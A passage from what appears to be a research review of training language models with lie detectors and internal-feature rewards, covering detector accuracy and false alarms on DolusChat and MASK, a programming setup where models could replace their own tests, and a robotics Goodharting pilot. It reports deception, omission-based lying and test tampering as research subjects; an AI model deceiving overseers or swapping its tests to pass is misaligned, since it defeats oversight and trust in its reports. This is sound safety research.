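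Honesty improved only when the detector caught most lies, and consistently good results required it to catch at least 90%. Cundy and Gleave had also found that the policy must not move too far from its starting point. Hollinsworth and colleagues held this distance constant, so they did not test larger changes.

The detector's training examples mainly affected how often it raised false alarms. Detectors trained on a different dataset, MASK, led to about as little undetected deception as the originals, but with Qwen models they flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. Within DolusChat, too, a sensitive detector trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the truthful answers that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote for its own training.

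False alarms waste the expensive evaluator's time, but the evaluator still recognizes that the wrongly flagged answers are true. A version of the method without this evaluator gives every flagged answer a bad score, true or not. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, this version nevertheless ended with roughly 10% to 20% undetected deception, about the same as the full method.

It is still uncertain what these detectors measure. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and found that some of those presented as deception detectors had learned to detect lies instead. The difference matters for DolusChat, where leaving out an important fact counts as deceptive even if every sentence is true. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) cites an argument by Cooney, Africa and Irving that a fair test of a lie detector needs models that demonstrably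 hold information contradicting what they say. DolusChat partly meets this standard because the relevant facts are in the prompt. A close look at one example in Cundy and Gleave's paper suggested that their detector relied heavily on whether an answer was true, and to some extent on spurious features.

### The links these experiments test

The validity argument for a state-based objective has four links, from the state of the world to the decision to train. The three main experiments test the later links much better than the first one.

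| Experiment | State to observation | Observation to belief | Belief to reward | Reward to the decision to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Not tested | Web searches checked the readings | Tested for false claims but not for true ones | Hallucinations fell, by the count of the model that supplied the labels |
| Wong and colleagues | The model could replace its tests, but the researchers kept the real ones | Not tested separately | Known cheating checked the readings, which drifted | Most runs with real detectors failed in programming |
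| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Not tested, since the prompt states the facts | Not tested separately | Labelled lies checked the detector at several settings | Deception fell when the detector caught most lies |

None of these experiments used a physical sensor. In the hallucination study, the facts are outside the computer, but the student can't alter them or the text from which the original Gemma learned about them. In the lie-detector study, the "world" is a few paragraphs in a prompt, so a model that repeats a false statement from those paragraphs counts as honest.

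The programming environment is the closest match to the example of the photograph over the lens. The test function is a software sensor that the model can replace, and the real tests reveal the true state. However, the probe measured signs of deception instead of estimating whether the program worked, so training penalized suspected tampering and did not reward the inferred state.

A small robotics experiment used a known but simulated physical state. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* took features from inside Octo, a model that controls robots, and used them to choose among possible action sequences. The features reflected the stages of the task and, in a pilot, were associated with its outcome. Sequences chosen by these features scored much higher than randomly chosen ones. But the robot succeeded in only one of four test episodes, all of which Octo completed when left alone. Choosing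 sequences at random, or by random features, also led to one success in four.

Four episodes are too few to estimate a success rate, and the experiment used the features to select actions, not to train the model. Still, selecting actions with the features gave no measurable benefit, even though they had been informative about success before they were used this way.
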